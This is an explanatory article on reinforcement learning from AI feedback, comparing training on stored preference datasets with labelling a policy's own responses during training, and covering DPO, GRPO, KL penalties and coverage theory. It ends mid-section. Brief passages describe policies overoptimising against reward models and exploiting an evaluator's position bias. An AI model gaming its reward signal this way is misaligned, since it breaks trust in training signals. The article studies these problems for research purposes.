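# Generating AI feedback during reinforcement learning versus training on a fixed feedback dataset

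## How AI feedback enters training, and what can be fixed or fresh

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using judgements of its answers made by a language model, often a different one. The method began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they picked. Human comparisons are slow and expensive. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) that a language model's comparisons cost less than a tenth as much.

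Cheap labels also let developers choose when to collect them. Developers who relied on paid raters could refresh their labels about once a week, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports for the early Claude and Llama 2 models. When the rater is a model, developers can generate labels during the training run, for text that the model being trained wrote moments earlier, or collect the labels once and train on the saved file. This choice involves three separate decisions.

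### The parts of the system

The *policy* is the model being trained. It receives a *prompt*, such as a question or a post to summarise, and writes a *response* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The policy assigns each token a probability, which gives the whole response a probability too. Training makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, form a *preference pair*.

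The *annotator* is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses. Lee and colleagues give it instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and two candidates, and end the prompt where the verdict should come. They then read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", so a label can be a split such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because the order of the candidates affects the result, they run each pair in both orders and average the results. The labels are usable but noisy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that Google's PaLM 2 Large agreed with human raters on 69 to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* cites a figure of only about 70% for agreement between human raters.

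Many systems train a *reward model* on the annotator's preference labels instead of running the annotator on every response. The reward model gives each response a single numerical score. Developers usually build it from a copy of an existing language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number. An annotator can also score responses directly. Lee and colleagues ask it for a rating from 1 to 10, weight each possible rating by its probability, and rescale the average to run from −1 to 1. *Evaluator* here means whatever supplies the training signal, whether a reward model, an annotator, or an annotator applying written criteria.

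### From comparisons to scores

Something has to connect "this one is better" with a number. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

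Suppose one summary scores 3 and another scores 2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. The prediction is 88% for a gap of 2 and 50% for equal scores. It depends only on the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 give the same result as 3 and 2. A reward model fitted this way therefore has no natural zero, and its raw score for a single response means little.

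To fit the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, so wrongly ranked pairs influence the fit more.

The Bradley-Terry formula is a simplification, because a single score per response cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also trained a model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner without scoring either alone. With the same base model and data, it did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model on ordinary chat but picked the better answer in 94.7% of reasoning pairs, compared with 86.4% for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry is still the default, partly because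 most reinforcement learning algorithms need a single score for each response.

### The KL penalty

A policy that chases the score without restraint will tend to find odd text that scores well for bad reasons. The standard remedy keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy, the *reference model*, and charges the policy for moving away from it. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, training maximises

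$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also discourages collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

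The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalises. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of score makes a response 2.7 times likelier relative to its rivals, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times, which is roughly 5% per token over a 200-token response. Policies can diverge even further. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the divergence passed 25 in one of Anthropic's 2022 runs, which makes a typical response some 70 billion times likelier under the trained policy than under the model it started from. A reward model trained on the starting model's text may be unreliable on such responses.

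### Two ways to update the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues ran the ideal solution backwards: if the best policy follows from the scores, the scores follow from the policy. The implied score of a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and since Bradley-Terry uses only gaps, that awkward term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores:

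$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

For each pair, direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the reference model and lowers that of the other. It makes the largest updates where the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

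Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works from scores instead of pairs. Its older relative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network to predict how well a response should do and rewards the policy for beating the prediction. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each an *advantage*:

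$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four responses with scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy then becomes likelier to write the response that beat its group and less likely to write the one that fell behind. For each token, the training objective is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

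averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group. Here $\rho_i$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated the response. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio much beyond 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise from the evaluator. Scores of 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so a small difference that may be pure noise is weighted as heavily as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a related bias toward questions whose answers vary little in correctness. When every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes to training only through the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. *Mechanistically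 Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the KL term, while *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the pair of responses, so it can be computed on old or newly written ones. GRPO needs responses from the current policy or a very recent copy, because $\rho_i$ has to stay near 1. Neither formula specifies where the scores or preferences come from.

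### Three separate questions

Responses are *on-policy* if the current policy wrote them and *off-policy* if another model or an older version of the policy did. Even a dataset that the policy wrote before training becomes off-policy once training changes the policy's weights. Guo and colleagues measured the difference and found that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, assigned markedly lower probability to summaries from PaLM 2 Small than to its own.

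Another question is when the response was labeled or scored. This is easy to confuse with who wrote the response, since responses are usually labeled soon after they are generated. But a developer could rewrite the annotator's instructions and rerun the annotator on a year-old file, giving old responses fresh labels. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe this kind of combination as possible but rare.

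The evaluator can also stay fixed or change during training. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score at step 10 and at step 10,000, so scores are comparable across the run. But it is vulnerable to *reward model drift*, the loss of accuracy as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model learned from. Retraining the reward model can restore its accuracy, but scores from before and after retraining are then not fully comparable.

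| Method | Who wrote the responses the policy learns from | When the labels or scores arrive | Does the evaluator change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a stored AI-labelled dataset | Another model, or the policy before training | Before training | No; training never consults it |
| Standard RLAIF with a frozen reward model | The current policy | Preference labels before the policy's training, scores during it | No |
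| Direct scoring by an annotator | The current policy | During training | No |
| Online DPO with an annotator | The current policy | During training | No |
| Self-rewarding models | The current policy | During training | Yes, because the policy is the evaluator |
| Reward model retrained during training | The current policy | During training, both new preference labels and scores | Yes, at each retraining |

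The row for standard RLAIF needs two entries under timing, because the reward model scores new responses during the run but was trained on preference data from before it. The annotator in direct scoring is also frozen, but it wasn't fitted to a narrow set of responses from the starting policy. Lee and colleagues therefore offer direct scoring as a way to avoid the problem of reward models becoming stale.

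### The dispute over "online"

The literature has no agreed name for feedback that enters training twice in this way. Many authors call reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model *online*. Guo and colleagues do so because the policy writes each response during training and the reward model is always available to score it. *DeepSeekMath* classifies methods only by the source of the responses, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) counts the original RLHF as online for the same reason. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, also use the word this way, but stress that their online method's reward signal comes from the same dataset that the offline method trains on.

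Other papers call the same procedure *offline*. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reserves "online" for training that can query the real source of preferences as it runs. It therefore classes PPO with a fixed reward as offline and calls the scores pseudo-labels. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) runs PPO and describes its setting as offline. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online RLHF means alternating between reward learning and policy learning on a growing preference dataset. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) uses "online access" more loosely, to mean being able to get feedback on any response to a training prompt, whoever wrote it.

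Gao and colleagues acknowledge that no unified definition exists and choose "online" for simplicity. Dong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep that paper's strict definition of offline. However, they call their own recipe online, although its preferences come from a model they trained beforehand on public data. They use this model in place of people because open-source teams cannot afford continuous human labeling.

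A frozen reward model adds no preference information beyond its dataset, but it may still teach the policy something that training directly on that dataset does not. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports a small experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Plain DPO on a stored dataset reached a score of 2.15. A method that generated new responses in stages and labelled them with a reward model fitted to the same dataset reached 2.59. Replacing about two thirds of the stored comparisons with fresh ones, while keeping the total the same, raised the score to 2.67. Most of the gain therefore came without new preference information. The suggested explanation is that learning to tell good responses from bad takes less data than learning to write good ones. One experiment at this scale is weak evidence for that explanation,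 but it does show that generating fresh responses is distinct from collecting fresh preference information.

*Online feedback* is a label or score that an evaluator produces during training for a response the policy has just written. Standard RLAIF, direct scoring and online DPO all use online feedback, but they differ in what the label or score is based on.

The distinction matters most when reading comparisons, because papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Tang and colleagues hold the preference data constant and vary where the responses come from, so their finding that online beats offline is about the source of the responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that its online algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. But Tang and colleagues would call its offline baseline online, because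 the policy already learns from its own new responses, scored by a frozen reward model. The online algorithm differs from that baseline in where the preference labels come from, whether the reward model keeps learning, and its better method of choosing which responses to label.

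## Training on a fixed feedback dataset

To build a fixed dataset, a developer collects prompts, generates several responses to each, runs an annotator over them and saves everything to a file. The developer then trains on the file without calling the annotator again.

### Building the file

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known public example in *UltraFeedback*. They took 63,967 instructions from six public collections and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. For each instruction they picked four models at random, which gave 255,864 responses. They included several sizes of the same model family because, if one family's responses were always good and another's always bad, a model trained on the labels could learn to reward a writing style instead of quality.

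GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and gave a reason for each rating. It scored all four responses to an instruction in a single prompt so that the same standard would apply to each. Ranking the responses by their average score yields up to six preference pairs per instruction and about 340,000 in all.

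The wording of the labelling prompt affects every model trained on the dataset. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score, judging each one separately. They trained one reward model on the overall scores and another on the four-part scores. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the overall-score model picked the response humans preferred 62.0% of the time and the four-part model 65.2%. On three other sets, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. The four-part model's better result on WebGPT may come from the finer criteria or from GPT-4 judging the responses side by side, since the two scoring methods differed in both ways.

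A developer can use the finished dataset to train the policy directly with DPO or to train a reward model. Much of the dispute over fixed datasets is about which use gets better results from the same data. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, starting from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When it was trained on UltraFeedback alone, its scores matched human preferences on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four test sets. Adding three public sets of human comparisons to the training data raised the average to 71.0%.

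### What speaks for a stored set

The developer pays for labelling once and can use the labels in any number of training runs. Others can also reuse the responses and relabel them. Two of the 2025 studies below ranked UltraFeedback's responses with a newer preference or reward model.

Stored data also makes runs repeatable. Tang and colleagues saved everything an online run had trained on and fed it to a second run in the same order. Losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge drastically. When the data matched exactly, the training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of each other for most of the run. Repeating an online run that closely requires a complete log of its responses, labels and batches.

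A fixed dataset also lets developers inspect the labels before training. They can read GPT-4's stored reasons to see why a response scored badly, and they can drop or rebalance pairs. In an online run, the model can learn to exploit an evaluator's quirks before the developer notices them. The preference model that Tang and colleagues used slightly favoured whichever response came first, even though they had shuffled the order during its training. Online training exploited this bias until they scored each pair in both orders and compared the results.

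### The main controlled comparison

Despite these advantages, there is evidence that policies learn less from stored responses than from their own. Tang and colleagues tested this most carefully, by checking whether on-policy responses help when the underlying preference information stays the same.

The experimenters began with four public datasets of human comparisons, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat (the last from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models). On these they trained an 11-billion-parameter *golden preference model*, which takes two responses together and predicts which one is preferred. They then treated its predictions as the true preferences, using it to relabel all the training pairs and later to evaluate the finished policies. They did not use the human labels again. This let them query the "true" preference as often as they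 liked, which would be too expensive with people.

In the offline arm, the policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a 770-million-parameter *proxy* preference model first learned from those same pairs and was then frozen. The policy wrote two new responses to each prompt, and the proxy picked the winner. Both arms minimised the same loss, a relative of DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO):

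$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_l|x)}\right]-\frac12\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the starting policy, the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. The loss reaches zero when the bracket equals $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 5, so training tries to make the preferred response about 150 times likelier, relative to the other, than it was at the start. DPO's loss has no such stopping point and keeps falling as the gap grows.

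Tang and colleagues compared the quality each arm reached at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. Comparing the arms after equal numbers of steps would be misleading, because one method may move the policy faster. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. The opponent was strong because it had trained online against the golden model itself.

Both arms showed overoptimisation, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. At equal KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its best checkpoint beat the best offline one on all four datasets. The margin was wide on summarisation and helpfulness and narrower on the other two. If anything, the tuning favoured the offline arm, because its results pool a sweep over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online arm used one setting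 throughout.

### Five explanations and their tests

Both arms used the same labels, so the labels don't explain this result. The online policy trains on responses from a succession of policies, but this added variety seems to explain little of the result either. Tang and colleagues saved every prompt, response and label from an online run, shuffled the examples and trained a new policy on them offline. On most datasets, the new policy did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way.

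In the original run, the policy trained on each pair of responses just after generating them. Shuffling changes this timing, so the policy may train early on responses that only a much later version would generate, and may not train on its own early responses until the end. The shuffled run came much closer to the online result on chat than on the other tasks.

With light shuffling, results stayed about the same as with online training, and they dropped only once the disorder passed a certain level. A policy can evidently learn from slightly outdated responses, so a training system doesn't need to refresh them after every update.

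The experimenters also tested whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from. They replaced them with pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled the new pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy. In theory, the best policy under this loss should improve on the policy that generated the data. But the derivation assumes that the data could contain any possible response, and a trained policy produces only a small part of that range.

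The proxy's accuracy was a third possible explanation, but classification accuracy did not predict response quality. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also serve as a classifier, since its probabilities imply which of two responses is better. The proxy classified roughly 70–90% of its training data correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. However, the offline policies that classified better did not write noticeably better responses, and the online policies wrote the best responses despite classifying the stored pairs slightly worse than chance. Offline training made the preferred responses less likely, but it still improved classification because it reduced the probability of the rejected responses more.

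In the same measurements, the proxy's accuracy on the online policy's new responses fell during the run because those responses became less like the pairs it was trained on. The proxy stayed more accurate than either policy used as a classifier, but this decline, known as reward model drift, may partly explain why the online policy eventually overoptimised.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the contrastive loss caused the gap between online and offline training. They switched to a loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, and the gap remained on the datasets other than chat. With this loss, the shuffled replay did about as well as the online run, so the variety of responses may matter more here than their order. The remaining possible explanation was policy size. Larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline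 training but did not close it. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay shrank faster on two of the three tasks tested. For large models, order may therefore matter less and coverage more.

A last set of runs varied which models generated the stored response pairs. Training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. It worked badly when pairs combined a response from an early online policy with one from a late online policy, even though those responses contrasted strongly. These results suggest that a fixed dataset should include at least some responses from the model that will be trained.

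The experiment has three limitations. The main runs used 770-million-parameter models from the older T5 family. The comparison does not account for the extra compute that online training requires. The online arm used a frozen preference model, so the results do not show what fresh labels from a live annotator would add.

### What the data fails to cover

Theorists have tried to say precisely what stored pairs lack. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, start from a ratio. Suppose the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ wrote the stored responses. The data covers a policy $\pi$ if, for some constant $C$,

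$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; C.$$

With $C = 100$, the policy is at most 100 times as likely as the reference model to write any given response. *Global coverage* requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, while *local coverage* requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is a very strong requirement. If each token in a 200-token response has probability one half under the reference model, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Some possible policy always writes that response, so $C$ must be at least $10^{60}$.

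Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while reinforcement learning against a reward model needs only local coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference model generates only two. If it generates each of those half the time, a policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two. Half of the second policy's responses are the third one, which nobody has judged, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. DPO's formula comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but the loss enforces that penalty only on the stored responses.

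Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so it would sample the third response and penalise it. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$, which is 20 for scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. For both methods, the bound on the distance from the best policy grows with $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned scores on the kind of response in the dataset. If $C$ is 100 times larger, $\varepsilon$ must be 10,000 times smaller to keep the same bound. The bound for reinforcement learning uses the local $C$, which is never larger than the global one but can still be very large, since a modest average KL divergence allows a huge ratio on individual responses.

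If the problem is missing KL control, a developer should be able to fix it without collecting new labels. Song and colleagues tried this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which runs DPO on stored pairs and samples unlabelled responses from the current policy only to compute the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose by about four points. Both models still trailed published results for PPO, so missing KL control seems to explain only part of the gap.

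A fixed dataset may also lack some good responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO update gives no direct signal about a response that never appears in the data. The policy can still learn about such a response indirectly, because a neural network shares its parameters across responses. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. A missing response therefore does less harm when the dataset contains a similar one. They recommend regenerating the data in rounds, so that each round covers the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

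### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Coverage theory explains how DPO can go wrong, but not why it should help to sample from the policy and score the samples with a frozen reward model. Neither the reward model nor the sampling adds any preference information to the stored pairs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning against a learned reward model produces the same policy as training directly on the fixed dataset. This holds if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules and training finds the true optimum in each case.

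Experiments contradicted the theorem. Reward models and DPO policies were trained from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs, using Pythia, a family of small open models, and a summarisation dataset. In the "online" version, the policy generated 25 responses per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. After the same number of training steps, this version had a higher win rate than DPO on the fixed pairs, as judged by GPT-4o. Applying it to a policy already trained with DPO improved that policy further without new human labels.

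Each round of this procedure samples responses from one version of the policy, so they are fully on-policy only when the round begins. A developer could store these responses. The result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that stored pairs work better when they come from a policy close to the starting one.

Swamy and colleagues then considered other explanations for the gap. Better regularisation couldn't explain it, because both versions used the same KL term. Adding new prompts and nearly tripling the training set changed almost nothing, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely made the optimisation easier. The advantage also didn't depend on a reward model's ability to learn from a wide mix of sources, since a second round still helped when all the original pairs came from one model.

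Their own explanation, like the one in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, is that judging is easier to learn than writing. For example, checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than knowing the right turn at every junction. If the rule behind the preferences is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

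Some evidence supports this explanation directly. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as classifiers, even with the same architecture and data. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is not very demanding. The remaining support comes from ruling out other explanations, and all these experiments concern summarisation. If the explanation is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as producing it.

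A developer's fixed set of labels may be more useful for training a reward model than for training the policy, provided the developer has the resources to generate and score new responses.

### The case for stored pairs

Other work finds that the quality of stored data matters more than who wrote it. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after supervised fine-tuning and five stored responses per prompt, ranked by a large reward model. They varied either the preferred or the rejected response in the training pairs while keeping the other fixed. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with reference answers and the scores are corrected for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

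When the rejected response was always the worst one, upgrading the preferred response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred response was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5, whatever the rejected response was. In another test, the preferred responses stayed the same while the quality gap within pairs roughly doubled or tripled, and the score rose by at most 1.4 points. The untrained model scored 12.7, so training on stored pairs alone could nearly triple its score.

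The accompanying theory gives a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, the result is simply $\pi_w$. From this Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses set a ceiling on DPO. The conclusion is exact only in that special case. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.1 the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the policy can move well beyond imitation of the preferred responses.

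Their experiments still show that much of the model's performance comes from imitating the preferred responses. When they kept the best responses as the preferred ones and drew the rejected ones from the current policy, the model scored 37.6. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses alone scored 35.8, so adding on-policy rejected responses helped only a little. Making 10% of the data on-policy did help, though. It raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

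These findings seem hard to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that high-quality responses from a distant policy were almost useless. The two studies differ in the model, the loss and the source of the good responses, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Model size is a plausible explanation, since the gap also narrowed with larger policies in the earlier study.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that such results differ because the better source of training data depends on how good the policy already is. They trained three models for two rounds each, using either UltraFeedback's stored responses or the policy's own. The same preference model labelled both kinds of response. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

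| Model | Before training | One round, stored | One round, own | Two rounds, stored | Stored, then own | Two rounds, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through extensive post-training, improved far more when trained on its own responses than on stored pairs. Phi-2 got worse after one round on its own responses, although the differences between its results are all small. Zephyr did better with stored pairs at first, but after one round on them it did much better with its own responses. Training it on its own responses throughout left it 14 points behind training on stored pairs first and then on its own responses.

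The suggested reason is that a weak policy rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own attempts provides little information about what a good response looks like, and it needs varied examples from other sources. A stronger policy already produces roughly the right kind of response and benefits from high-quality comparisons near its own level. To separate the effect of response quality from that of which model wrote the responses, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Higher quality therefore helped in the second round, and using on-policy responses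 gave a further gain.

A developer can test before training whether to use stored pairs or generate new ones. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two stored responses with each of two new responses from the policy. If the stored responses win more often, the developer trains on them; otherwise, the developer generates new pairs. The policy's own responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, in line with the results of the first round. After Zephyr trained for a round on stored pairs, its responses won 66%, and the test correctly favoured switching to new pairs. The test's one mistake across the three models came after Zephyr trained for a round on its own responses, when it won 58% of comparisons but still improved more from stored pairs. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and a different preference model or a better stored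 set would change the point at which new pairs become the better choice.

Current open recipes follow a similar order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is all public. The reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on stored synthetic pairs, then reinforcement learning, and they improve at each stage. DPO taught the models things that further supervised fine-tuning did not, and it prepared them for reinforcement learning. For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the team also adjusted the lengths of the stored responses to encourage shorter answers, which is easy to do with a fixed dataset.

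Olmo 3's preference pairs are based on delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. A strong model writes the preferred response and a weak one writes the rejected response, so the label comes from which model wrote each response. This idea conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred response matters most. They could both be true if a large gap is enough to teach a model something and a better preferred response teaches it more, but neither study settles the question.

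Relying on a single strong-weak pair of models may also be limiting. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with the preference data mix built for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The average gain across seven benchmarks was 0.55% when one pair of models wrote all the responses, 0.79% with a few pairs and 1.45% with more. The evidence for using more pairs is tentative because more than half of the largest gain came from one benchmark, but it is consistent with Cui and colleagues' decision to draw on 17 models.

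### When a fixed set is the sensible choice

A fixed dataset suits a policy that can't yet write responses as good as the stored ones, which is usually the case early in post-training and for small models. The head-to-head test by Sun and colleagues checks whether a policy is at this stage with a few thousand judgements. A fixed dataset also suits short training that keeps the policy close to where it began, because the stored pairs remain nearly on-policy throughout. They remain so for longer if the starting policy wrote some of the responses.

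A stored dataset may be the only workable option if the annotator is slow or expensive, or if someone must approve the labels before a model learns from them. A developer who has enough computing power to generate responses but no budget for more labels would probably do better to train a reward model on it. If running a reward model is too demanding, HyPO's unlabelled samples at least keep the policy from drifting into regions the data never covered.

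The case for a fixed dataset weakens as training continues. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from its first round on stored pairs and 3.0 from its second, while training on its own responses would have given it 12.5. A developer who plans several rounds should therefore repeat the head-to-head test after each one and stop using the stored pairs once the policy's own responses give better results.

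## Labelling the policy's own responses during training

A developer who stops using a fixed dataset of response pairs needs each new response judged soon after the policy writes it. An annotator can compare two responses or score each one separately. DPO and similar methods can use comparisons directly, while PPO and GRPO use scores. The format also affects how often the annotator is right and how many times it has to run.

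### Online AI feedback, step by step

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback (OAIF). It works with any loss that needs only a preferred and a rejected response. They tested it with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops pushing once the policy separates the two responses by a set margin. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
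2. Ask the annotator for the probability that each is better, then swap the responses and ask again.
3. Average the two results. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
4. Compute the loss on this pair, update the policy and go on to new prompts.

The swap in the second part corrects for position bias, the tendency to favour the first or second response regardless of content. Suppose the annotator's log-odds in favour of response A would be $d$ without position bias, and appearing second adds $b$ to a response's log-odds. The annotator then gives A a probability of $\sigma(d-b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(d+b)$ when it comes second. The average of the two is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.88, which favour different responses, but their average of 0.57 favours A. Without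 the bias, the probability would have been 0.62, so averaging preserves the preference for A but makes it weaker.

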